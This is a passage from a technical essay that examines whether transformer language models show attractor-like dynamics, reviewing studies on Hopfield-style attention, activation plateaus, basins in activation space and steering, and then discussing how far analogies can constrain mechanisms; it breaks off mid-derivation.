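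Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single update is enough to retrieve a pattern when the patterns are well separated, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. If some patterns are similar to each other and far from the rest, the state can settle near the average of that group, at what they call a metastable state.

Ramsauer and colleagues used this theory to classify attention heads in BERT, an earlier language model. For each head, they counted the smallest number of tokens that together received 90 per cent of the attention. Heads in the lower layers often averaged over more than half of the text, while heads in the last layers mostly concentrated on between 1/32 and 1/8 of it. They interpret these averages as fixed points and metastable states, but the counts describe the attention weights in a single step. A head with $\beta = 2$ and a head with $\beta = 10$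 could have similar weights for suitable queries, even though only one would be close to its fixed point. Researchers could check how close each head is by feeding its output back in as its next query.

### What a standard transformer lacks

A standard transformer does not repeat the Hopfield update, and the differences go beyond the number of steps.

| Repeated Hopfield update | Pass through a standard transformer |
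|---|---|
| Applies the same rule at every step | Uses different weights in each layer |
| Continues until the state settles | Stops after a fixed number of layers |
| Averages the stored patterns themselves | Averages separately learned values |
| Keeps the stored patterns constant | Computes new keys in every layer |
| Replaces the state with the average | Adds the output to the residual stream |
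| Contains no other operations | Combines several heads and adds normalisation and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately |

The first two differences make it hard even to define an attractor. A fixed point is a state that a rule leaves unchanged, but a 32-layer model applies 32 different rules once each. Layer 11 may change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged.

Sharing weights between layers would solve that problem but would not guarantee convergence. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, point out that there is no reason to expect an ordinary transformer with shared weights to settle at a fixed point. In attention, token A's influence on token B generally differs from B's influence on A, so attention lacks the symmetry that Hopfield's proof relies on.

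Text generation is different because it repeats one rule. The model reads the text so far, adds a token and reads the longer text with the same weights. The state is the text, since the text determines all the activation vectors. Suppose a model reads only the last 1,000 tokens and always picks the most probable next token. There are finitely many texts of that length, so the model must eventually return to one of them and then repeat itself forever. This loop is an attractor if slightly different texts also lead into it. A model that samples tokens at random can leave such a loop.

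An attractor of the generation loop would therefore be a recurring passage or a persistent topic. Its existence would not imply that any activation vector is stable from one layer to the next.

### A transformer built to descend an energy

Hoover and colleagues derived the architecture of their Energy Transformer from an energy function. The network applies one block repeatedly to a set of tokens. In their main example, the tokens are patches of an image, and the network fills in the half that are hidden.

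The energy has two parts. The attention part is low when each patch's query matches the keys of a few other patches. The other part comes from a Hopfield network whose learned memories describe what image patches usually look like. In continuous time, the tokens move in a direction that never raises the total energy, and the network approximates this with small steps. The published examples show images after 12 steps.

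Hoover and colleagues had to change attention to make this work. A token affects the energy both through its own query and through its key, which is compared with other tokens' queries. The update that lowers the energy therefore has two terms. The first is ordinary attention with values determined by the queries and keys. The second, which standard attention lacks, adjusts a token according to which other tokens attend to it. The block has no separate value matrix, and its counterpart to the feed-forward layer uses the same weights for input and output.

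The extra term is also why repeating Ramsauer and colleagues' update would not be enough. Their proof holds the keys constant, but in a transformer the tokens that supply the keys also change. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) describes an electronic version of the Energy Transformer whose energy matches the original except that it omits the normalisation. In these designs, "energy" describes the mechanism because the designers derived the update from the energy. For a model trained without an energy, similar formulas don't establish that the word describes its mechanism.

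### Tokens that gather into clusters

Another group of results keeps ordinary attention but removes most of the transformer around it. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat the tokens of one text as particles that move according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j P_{ij} V x_j ,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation vector of token $i$, $P_{ij}$ is the attention it pays to token $j$, and $V$ is the value matrix. Time $t$ stands for depth. Because the vectors usually grow without limit, most of the theorems describe their positions after dividing out this growth.

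The outcome depends mainly on $V$. If $V$ is the identity matrix, the tokens move from almost all starting positions to the corners of a convex polytope with far fewer corners than there are tokens. If $V$ has a single, positive largest eigenvalue, and the queries and keys meet a further condition, the tokens gather on at most three parallel planes. If $V$ is minus the identity and the queries and keys match, all tokens collapse to the origin.

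These clusters are groups of tokens from one text whose activation vectors become similar, not groups of latents that fire together. The initial tokens also determine where the clusters form, so the theorems do not describe a fixed store of memories shared by all texts. The theorems assume infinite depth and the same weights in every layer, and they leave out multiple heads, feed-forward layers and the usual normalisation. At least one language model, ALBERT, does share weights between layers.

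Real models may be too shallow for the final clusters to matter. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, describes long metastable periods in which tokens form several clusters before they eventually gather together. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, estimated how long such a period lasts in a minimal model without learned query, key or value matrices. For $N$ tokens with $N$ dimensions each, the number of steps before small clusters merge grows as

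$$\tau \sim \frac{1}{N}\, e^{\beta \sqrt{N}\, \Delta} ,$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much more similar tokens are within a cluster than between the two closest clusters. With 1,024 tokens and $\Delta = 1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.5 makes the clusters last about 3,000 times as long. An arrangement can therefore survive every layer of a real model without being an attractor.

In the same study, the tokens of one large cluster came back together after being scattered slightly. When they were scattered further, each token attended mainly to its nearest neighbours, and the cluster broke into many small ones. A test with only small disturbances would have missed this breakup. The threshold depended on $\beta$ times the squared size of the disturbance, so sharper attention made the large cluster easier to break.

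### Memory without attractors

Trained transformers clearly have associative memory in the sense that they can retrieve one thing when given another. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, uses the term for learned links between two representations and describes evidence that transformers store these links in the output matrix of attention. Retrieving a linked item takes one lookup and does not require the network to settle into a stable state. Khona and Fiete similarly argue that in the brain, a few feed-forward steps can retrieve a memory from partial information and correct errors.

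An architecture that could work as a memory may also fail to learn to do so. The Hopfield formula describes what attention can store, but not what it will store after training. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) trained standard transformers to recall the partner of a given item from a list of pairs. The transformers did not learn the task when trained directly on longer lists, so the researchers had to start with short lists and lengthen them gradually.

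*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) tested whether linear transformers, which omit the softmax, can recover a weakened response, an effect known from animal learning. In the paper's theory, adding unrelated items to the memory leaves the response to a cue unchanged or weakens it further, and trained models also showed no recovery in controlled tests. These results fit a memory that stores and retrieves associations without restoring them, but they may not carry over to softmax attention.

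### Tests from neuroscience

Neuroscientists cannot measure a brain's energy function directly either, so they test for the behaviour that attractors should produce. Khona and Fiete expect an attractor network's states to lie in a small part of the available space and to return there quickly after a disturbance. They also expect the same set of states to persist over time, across conditions and after the input that selected a state has gone.

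To have attractors, a network must return to them after a disturbance, but this alone is not sufficient. A feed-forward layer that projects every input onto a plane removes any disturbance perpendicular to that plane in one step, yet it has no feedback to hold the state in place. Khona and Fiete therefore give the most weight to whether the states persist when conditions change.

The head-direction system of rodents passes all of these tests. Its cells track which way the animal is facing, and the population's states form a ring. Activity returns to the ring after natural disturbances, and the ring persists during REM sleep, when the animal is not sensing its surroundings in the usual way. In the system that holds the eyes still, activity persists in the dark after the command to move has ended. When researchers weakened the connections between the cells, the activity faded sooner, which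 is evidence that feedback sustains it.

In a premotor area of the mouse brain, activity before a choice moves towards one of two states. After a disturbance, it either returns to the original state or jumps to the other, and when it jumps, the mouse makes the wrong choice. This experiment links the basins to behaviour as well as to the geometry of the activity.

These tests are harder to interpret for a pass through the layers of a transformer. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) liken partial recovery after a disturbance to a "pseudo-attractor", but this recovery could come from the kind of feed-forward projection that Khona and Fiete warn about. Persistence is also weaker evidence, because the residual stream carries a vector forward unless a layer changes it. If the layers added nothing, every state and every disturbance would persist unchanged.

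Even a structure that is stable across conditions may not be an attractor. The token embeddings of the months are the same in every text, so any circle they form would persist across topics without any dynamics. Clusters of co-active latents might change with the mixture of texts, as expected if topics produce them. Neither result would be evidence of feedback within a single pass.

The generation loop offers a closer parallel to the animal experiments. Researchers could let a model write about a topic, delete the original prompt and have it continue from its own output alone. They could then insert an unrelated passage and check whether the text returns to the topic. If continuations from many different prompts kept returning to the same few topics, that would be evidence for attractors in the loop. The model would also have to run until everything it wrote before the disturbance had left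 its context window, because that earlier text could otherwise explain the return.

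## Do perturbed activations return to where they were?

Researchers can disturb one activation vector at an early layer of a language model, run the remaining layers, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. "Return" then has to mean that the two runs become more alike from layer to layer, because each layer applies its own weights and the vector cannot simply go back to its old position.

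### Rotating an activation vector

The obvious way to disturb a vector is to add another one, but this changes its length as well as its direction. In hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given activation vector, so adding a random vector of equal length makes the result about 41 per cent longer. A rotation keeps the length fixed. To rotate an activation vector $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction $d$, researchers take the part of $d$ that is perpendicular to $a$, written $d_\perp$, and calculate

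$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, a + \sin(\alpha)\, |a|\, \frac{d_\perp}{|d_\perp|} .$$

For example, if $a = (10, 0)$ and $d = (3, 4)$, then $d_\perp = (0, 4)$, and rotating $a$ by 30 degrees toward $d_\perp$ gives $(8.7, 5)$, which still has length 10.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, applied such rotations to the last token's vector near the start of GPT-2 Small. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by 68 per cent of its own length. Researchers call this flat region an activation plateau. It did not appear when the starting vectors were random.

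A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that plateaus should appear in any model that works well. Many similar texts have the same next word but produce slightly different activation vectors, so a model that predicts correctly has to ignore small differences around real activations. It doesn't need to do so around random vectors, which it never encounters. Heimersheim agreed that the result does not require superposition, but thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain how the model ignores the differences.

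Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line between two real activations instead. They used two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". After the first layer, they replaced the last token's vector with a mixture of the vectors from the two prompts and measured how far the final layer's vector moved. As the mixture shifted from one prompt to the other, this distance stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. The model's preference between the two predicted next words changed in much the same way.

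Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper in larger models and as training progressed. In models with random weights, the output changed at a nearly constant rate along the line, so training produces the plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was also close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues take this as a sign that both activations lie in the same stable region. But they divided each curve by the total change between its two ends, so a straight line shows only that the change is steady, not how large it is. The untrained models also produced straight lines.

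### What plateaus depend on

The layers flatten differences gradually. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) note that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report that feed-forward layers seem to do most of the flattening.

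Attention can also make a disturbed vector more like the undisturbed one without correcting the disturbance. These experiments usually disturb only the last token, so later layers can copy information into its vector from the intact earlier tokens. To rule this out, researchers have to remove the context.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activation vectors by adding up the decoder directions of latents. In one test of sensitivity, these vectors could behave like real activations if the latents had suitable sparsity, relative strengths and cosine similarities. But they did not have plateaus like those of real activations. They lack something that real activations have, perhaps because they break a rule about which latents can occur together or leave out a part of the activation that the autoencoder does not capture.

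### Why computing in superposition needs error correction

A network that only stores features in superposition can remove their interference once, when it reads them out. But if it also computes with them, each layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. An error of 0.1 per layer, always in the same direction, would add up to 1 after ten layers, enough to make an inactive feature look fully active. The network therefore has to remove small errors along the way without removing the features themselves.

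A threshold can correct errors by blocking small changes in feature readouts. If a disturbance of length 1 lies along a single feature direction, that feature's readout changes by 1. If the same length is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features, each readout changes by only 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 lets the single feature through and blocks the mixture. A network that corrects errors this way should therefore be more sensitive to feature directions than to mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

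Heimersheim and Mendel had already reported that rotating an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating it in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because further work suggested that the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference. The newer test avoids this problem by comparing pure directions with mixtures of the same directions.

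### The exponent p

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, which showed plateaus in their experiments. They rotated the last token's vector at layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they took the median over 30 short web texts and found what they call the plateau-breaking angle, where the response crossed a threshold. The threshold was half the largest response that both directions in the pair could reach.

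Most of their candidate features are contrastive directions. For example, a gender direction is the average difference between the activations for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 such directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages, and tested the 318 pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

For each pair, they mixed the two directions in different proportions. An angle $\varphi$ sets the mixture, with 0 degrees for the first direction alone, 90 degrees for the second alone and 45 degrees for equal parts. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions, they fitted the angles $\alpha$ for the mixtures with

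$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

This curve is a superellipse. If the two terms in brackets are the coordinates, it is an arc of a circle for $p = 2$ and approaches the corner of a square as $p$ grows. At $p = 2$, only the overall size of the disturbance matters after scaling each direction by its sensitivity. At very large $p$, each direction has an independent threshold, and the plateau ends only when the disturbance crosses one of them.

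If both directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture breaks the plateau at

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p} .$$

This ratio is 1 for $p = 2$, 1.05 for $p = 2.3$, 1.12 for $p = 3$ and 1.41 for an infinite $p$. With an exponent of 2.3, a mixture therefore has to go about 5 per cent further than a pure direction. This effect is small, but it is larger than the typical error of the fits, which was below 2 per cent.

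The next table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The MELBO method searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. Each of the "random differences" is the average of 30 differences between unrelated activations, so it resembles a contrastive direction without representing a concept.

| Directions | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
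| SAE decoder directions | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The contrastive directions also gave exponents of about 2.3 in five other models from different families. The average stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layers, the type of text, the threshold or the measure of the response. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

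The random differences are the most useful control, because they share the typical variation of real activations and still give an exponent close to 2. The result for latents is limited to the 33 most active ones in a dictionary of about 16,000, and very active latents may be unusual.

With an exponent of 2, a network could not favour all its features over the directions between them. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and a disturbance of length 1, and the response depends on the sum of the two readouts, each raised to the power $p$. With $p = 2$, the sum is 1 in every direction. With $p = 4$, it is 1 along either feature and 0.5 halfway between them. Giving the features different weights does not help at $p = 2$. With weights of 4 and 1, the sum is 2.5 halfway between the features but only 1 along the lower-weighted one. The problem is worse when there are more features than dimensions,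 because a sum of squares can single out at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

### What else could push p above 2?

An exponent above 2 does not require superposition. Suppose a network has two dimensions and two perpendicular features, $x$ and $y$, and the next layer squares each of them separately. If both start at zero, the output moves by

$$\sqrt{x^4 + y^4},$$

so the boundary at which it reaches a given size has $p = 4$. Each feature has a dimension to itself, and there is no interference to correct. What this network shares with the theory is that it processes the two directions separately and non-linearly.

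Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss other explanations for the plateaus. The model may have learned a general robustness, perhaps with broad basins of attraction. Or natural activations could lie on a curved manifold, and the layers could move disturbed vectors back towards it without using a fixed set of feature directions. The finding that the model treats contrastive directions differently from the controls would still hold under either explanation, but it would support different conclusions about the mechanism.

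The size of $p$ is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the language models' true features. To calibrate the method, the researchers used a small artificial network with 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many known features. There, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the true feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. The language models' 2.3 could therefore be a lower bound, measured along imperfect directions. But the artificial network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, and a weak preference for exactly the right directions could also produce 2.3.

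In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise the exponent $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They describe $p > 2$ as apparently necessary for a feature, but not sufficient.

A mixture in these experiments amounts to perturbing two features at once, so the test is relevant to co-activation. The researchers do not compare pairs that often occur together in text with pairs that rarely do. The exponents for the two groups might differ if training adapts error correction to common combinations.

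### A circle through activation space

Finlayson and colleagues rotated activation vectors all the way round. Their spherical probe is a circle of vectors that starts at an activation $x$ and heads in a perpendicular direction $u$ of length one:

$$\gamma(\theta) = |x| \left( \frac{x}{|x|} \cos\theta + u \sin\theta \right) .$$

The researchers ran every point of the circle through a block of one or more layers and measured how fast the output moves as $\theta$ changes. Where the speed is low, the layers keep nearby points closer together than they do elsewhere on the circle. They call a region of low speed between two peaks in speed a basin.

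This differs from the basin of an attractor because speed here is relative. If the output moved at a speed of 2 in the basin and 6 at its edges, the layers would double distances even inside the basin, so nearby points would still move apart. This possibility matters because activation vectors usually grow from layer to layer.

The researchers compared natural activations from three models with two kinds of synthetic ones that have similar statistics. They made "shuffled" activations by shuffling each coordinate's values separately across the natural ones, much as the null model for hubs shuffles each latent's firings. They drew "Gaussian" activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones.

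The speed curves of natural and synthetic activations looked much the same through a single layer. But when the researchers drew a circle through two activations and ran it through several layers, two natural activations usually had separate basins with a barrier of high speed between them, while two synthetic ones tended to share a basin.

The AUROC measures how well barrier height separates natural pairs from synthetic ones. It is the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

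| Model | AUROC, natural against shuffled pairs | AUROC, natural against Gaussian pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 0.963 |

This is strong evidence that the layers separate natural activations in a way they do not separate synthetic ones. The Gaussian activations have the same covariances as the natural ones, so pairwise correlations between coordinates cannot explain the barriers. Thresholds might explain them, because a natural activation may contain a few strong features, while a Gaussian one may contain weak traces of many, none strong enough to cross a threshold. Sparsity is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the artificial sums of latents in GPT-2 also lacked plateaus.

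Finlayson and colleagues also found signs of recovery in the length of the vectors. Natural activations grow moderately as they pass through a layer, while synthetic ones often shrink. When the researchers inserted synthetic activations into the model, the vectors' growth gradually approached the natural rate over successive layers. They interpret this as movement into more natural regions. But very different vectors can grow at the same rate, and a synthetic activation has no undisturbed run to return to, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between two runs.

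Some experiments removed all context except the marker that opens the text. The curves of vector growth were similar with and without context, so at least this pattern does not depend on attention copying information from earlier words. However, the model rarely runs without context in normal use.

### Steering into the Chinese basin

If basins affect what a model does, moving an activation into a different basin should change its output predictably. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They averaged the layer 16 activations for Wikipedia articles in each language and subtracted the English average from the Chinese one. Adding this difference to an English activation often makes the model's next token Chinese.

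The spherical probe showed two basins along this direction. With the context removed, activations in one basin led to English next tokens and those in the other led to Chinese ones. In a wider map that included Greek, each language had its own basin, and the English one was the largest.

A fixed steering vector can fall short of the Chinese basin or overshoot it, so the researchers chose a strength for each activation that moved it to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, they did not steer, because the output was usually Chinese already. They compared this method with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia activations, and with the best possible strength for each activation. Some tokens, such as punctuation, belong to neither language.

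| Choice of steering strength | Non-Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese tokens, other web text | Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Chinese tokens, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Lowest speed in the basin | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The paper's headline result is that the basin method produces 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4 per cent more Chinese tokens than tuned steering on the other web text. These relative changes correspond to 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. For non-Chinese tokens, the basin method closes about 37 per cent of the gap between tuned steering and the best possible result on the web text, but only about 9 per cent on Wikipedia.

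The improvement is statistically significant, and the method needs no tuning, so the location of the speed minimum contains useful information about the model's behaviour. But the comparison does not include another method that adapts the strength to each activation, such as moving every activation to the average Chinese position along the steering direction, so some of the gain may come simply from adapting the strength. The test also counts only the next token, so it cannot show whether the model would keep producing Chinese after a single push.

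### Moving a whole trajectory

Fernando and Guitchounts made much larger changes. They projected the path of activations through Llama 3.1 8B onto its first two principal components and laid a grid over this plane. At several layers, they moved ("teleported") the activation to each grid point and followed it through the next 12 half-layers, counting attention and feed-forward steps separately. Their "pseudo-attractor" could also be a feed-forward projection.

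Activations recovered best when perturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23. Their paths varied widely after perturbations at the first or last layer. These results suggest attractor-like behaviour in the middle layers, whereas the paper's abstract describes it in the lower layers.

The experiment used a single prompt, and its plots show only two of 4,096 dimensions. The paths could also seem to converge because the activations grow across layers. Suppose a displacement keeps its length of 1 while later layers add the same vector of length 20 to both runs. The runs would then look almost identical on a plot of the whole path, although no layer has removed any of the displacement.

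Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for attractors in text generation. Akarlar sampled 20 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, at least two answers were correct and at least two were hallucinated, meaning plausible but false. For example, the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" led to both Naypyidaw, the correct answer, and Yangon. Because the prompt is the same, both kinds of answer start from the same activation vectors and diverge only when the model samples different tokens.

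Akarlar then copied the activation vector at one layer and one step from a hallucinated run into a correct run, and vice versa, with 24 trials for each setting. At the most effective layer, inserting a hallucinated activation turned a correct answer into a hallucination in 87.5 per cent of trials. Inserting a correct activation corrected a hallucinated answer in at most 33.3 per cent. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 per cent for causing hallucinations and 16 per cent for correcting them. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

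The asymmetry may mostly reflect which answers are more common. Without intervention, 297 of the 540 answers to the 27 prompts were hallucinated (55 per cent) and 175 were correct (32 per cent). The imbalance was probably greater in the eight prompts used for copying activations, where fresh samples were correct only 10.4 per cent of the time. If the intervention only made the model sample a new answer, it would turn correct answers into hallucinations much more often than the reverse.

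A control could test this by copying an activation from one correct run into another and counting the hallucinations. The paper reports such controls only for rescuing hallucinated answers. In those controls, activations from a different prompt or from another hallucinated run succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, so the matching correct activation probably has some specific effect.

The highest figures are also unstable. The 87.5 per cent figure comes from layer 20, the best of 28 layers. Elsewhere in the study, the same intervention at the same layer and step succeeded in 58.3 per cent of trials, close to the overall share of hallucinated answers. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per setting.

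Even a reliable asymmetry would not show that activation vectors return to a hallucinated state. Once the model has written "Yangon", the word is part of the input to every later step. Replacing one activation vector does not remove the word, so its presence in the text may be why the answer persists.

### Averages and clusters called attractors

Some papers use the word "attractor" without perturbing any activations. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) ran prompts about fictional worlds through Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 24, prompts about *The Lord of the Rings* had similar activations even if they shared few words, and so did prompts about *Harry Potter*. Unless they say otherwise, they calculate a concept's attractor by averaging the activation vectors for its prompts.

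Any set of vectors has an average, whether or not the network moves activations towards it. The researchers hypothesise that the layers act together like one repeated contraction, a rule that brings all points closer together. To test this, they fitted a rule of the form $x \mapsto Mx + t$, applied several times, that takes a concept's early activations to its later ones, and they required the matrix $M$ to shrink distances. Every such rule has an attractor. For example, applying $x \mapsto 0.5x + 1$ repeatedly moves every number towards 2. The fitted rule has an attractor because of the form they chose, so only a comparison with other kinds of rule could show that the model works this way.

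The averages are still useful for recognising a topic, even if activations do not flow towards them. Chytas and Singh blocked answers whose activations were too similar to the average for a particular author. On the hardest version of a test with fictional authors, this could catch more than 90 per cent of the relevant questions while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact. The clearest clusters appear at different depths, such as layer 19 for programming languages and layer 24 for fictional worlds, and later layers then change the activations.

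Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, measure "attractor clustering quality". They collect the final layer's activation vectors from a generated text, divide them into clusters and calculate the silhouette score. For each vector, this compares the average distance $a$ to its own cluster with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)} .$$

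The overall score is the average over all vectors. For the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11 in two clusters, it is 0.90. This score is the same whether a sequence visits them in the order 0, 1, 10, 11, which switches clusters once, or 0, 10, 1, 11, which switches at every step. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a trajectory stays anywhere.

Zhang and colleagues report that real trajectories scored higher than a baseline with permuted time steps. If the permutation changed only the order, it could not have caused this difference. They also found that texts with higher scores tended to be more predictable to another language model, which makes the score a possible measure of text quality. Their theory includes a "semantic potential" that trajectories descend, but they say they infer it from behaviour rather than deriving it from the model's weights.

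### Which tests the studies meet

The next table compares the studies on two of the tests that neuroscientists use for attractors.

| Study | Recovery after a disturbance | Effect on the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Mendel | Partial: small rotations have little effect | Yes |
| Janiak and colleagues | Partial: small changes have little effect for dissimilar prompts | Yes, predictions switch at the boundary |
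| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Partial, and dependent on direction | Yes |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Partial: relative compression, and more natural growth | Yes, the language of the next token |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Partial: one prompt, seen in two dimensions | Not tested |
| Akarlar | Unclear without a matching control | Yes |
| Chytas and Singh | Not tested | Yes, but only through uses of the average |
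| Zhang and colleagues | Not tested | Correlation only |

Another of those tests is whether a state persists after its input is gone, and none of the studies shows this. A single pass gives a state little opportunity to persist in this way, and in Akarlar's generation experiment the earlier text was still present.

Existing methods could provide better evidence on recovery. Researchers could remove the context, disturb a natural activation and measure its distance from the undisturbed run in the full activation space after every layer. To allow for growth across layers, they would divide this distance by the typical distance between unrelated natural activations at the same layer. If the ratio fell steadily for disturbances in many directions, the two runs would be converging in the whole space, not just on a two-dimensional plot or in their final predictions.

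## When does an analogy constrain the mechanism?

An argument from analogy starts with known similarities between two systems and concludes that they are probably similar in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path. He predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attract electricity, and called for an experiment. Some nineteenth-century physicists had less success when they treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for musical harmonics. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way.

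With neural networks, the further similarity we infer from an analogy is usually a shared mechanism. For example, if latents fire together in the same patterns as atoms align in a magnet, perhaps the latents also influence each other as the atoms do.

### What an analogy can transfer

The economist John Maynard Keynes divided an analogy into three parts. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of everything nobody has settled yet. An argument from analogy predicts that something in the neutral part will turn out to be a similarity. For electric charges and the toy model's feature directions, the positive analogy includes a penalty for pairs that are too close. The negative analogy includes the fact that charges still repel each other when they are more than 90 degrees apart, while the penalty on feature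 directions stops at 90 degrees. For feature directions in a large language model, most of the comparison with charges is still neutral.

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. In both cases, for example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans gather.

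The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The two systems must share observable similarities (a material analogy), not just mathematics (a formal analogy). In the better-understood system, the known similarities must be causally linked to the property we want to transfer. Finally, the other system must not be known to lack any essential property or cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the first two conditions too strict in general, since analogies in mathematics are purely formal and Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve properties and the attraction to points. But the causal condition makes sense when we want to transfer a mechanism.

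A formal analogy can be exact and still leave the causes open. The voltage drop along a wire is the current times a constant, and the pressure drop along a pipe is the flow times a constant. Anything we can prove from one equation also holds for the other, but the equations do not determine what is flowing. Similarly, every theorem about the Ising formula applies to latents as well as magnets, including the result that units with no direct coupling can be correlated. In a magnet, the couplings describe interactions between atoms, but the formula alone cannot show that latents interact.

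Kaplan and Craver set a similar requirement for models of the brain in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). A model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. The toy model meets this requirement for its own polygons, because each pairwise penalty involves two columns of the weight matrix and training moves those columns to reduce the penalty. An Ising model fitted to latents would meet it only if the couplings corresponded to influences between latents.

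### The same probabilities from a hidden cause

A very different mechanism can produce the same probability for every firing pattern. Suppose each unit is active ($s_i = 1$) or silent ($s_i = -1$), and a hidden variable $z$ affects unit $i$ with weight $w_i$. For latents, $z$ might be how much a text is about cooking. Let the joint distribution be

$$P(s, z) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{z^2}{2} + z \sum_i w_i s_i\Big).$$

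For any fixed $z$, this is a product with one factor per unit, so the units are independent, and unit $i$ is active with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2 w_i z})$.

If nobody observes $z$, the probability of a firing pattern is the integral over all values of $z$. Let $a = \sum_i w_i s_i$, which is a fixed number for each pattern. Completing the square gives

$$-\frac{z^2}{2} + az = -\frac{(z-a)^2}{2} + \frac{a^2}{2} .$$

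The last term does not contain $z$, so it can move outside the integral:

$$P(s) \propto e^{a^2/2} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(z-a)^2/2}\, dz = \sqrt{2\pi}\; e^{a^2/2} .$$

The integral is the area under a bell curve centred on $a$. Moving the centre does not change the area, so the factor $\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the same for every pattern and drops out. Expanding the square in the remaining factor gives

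$$\frac{a^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 s_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, s_i s_j .$$

Because $s_i^2 = 1$, the first sum is also the same for every pattern. What remains is

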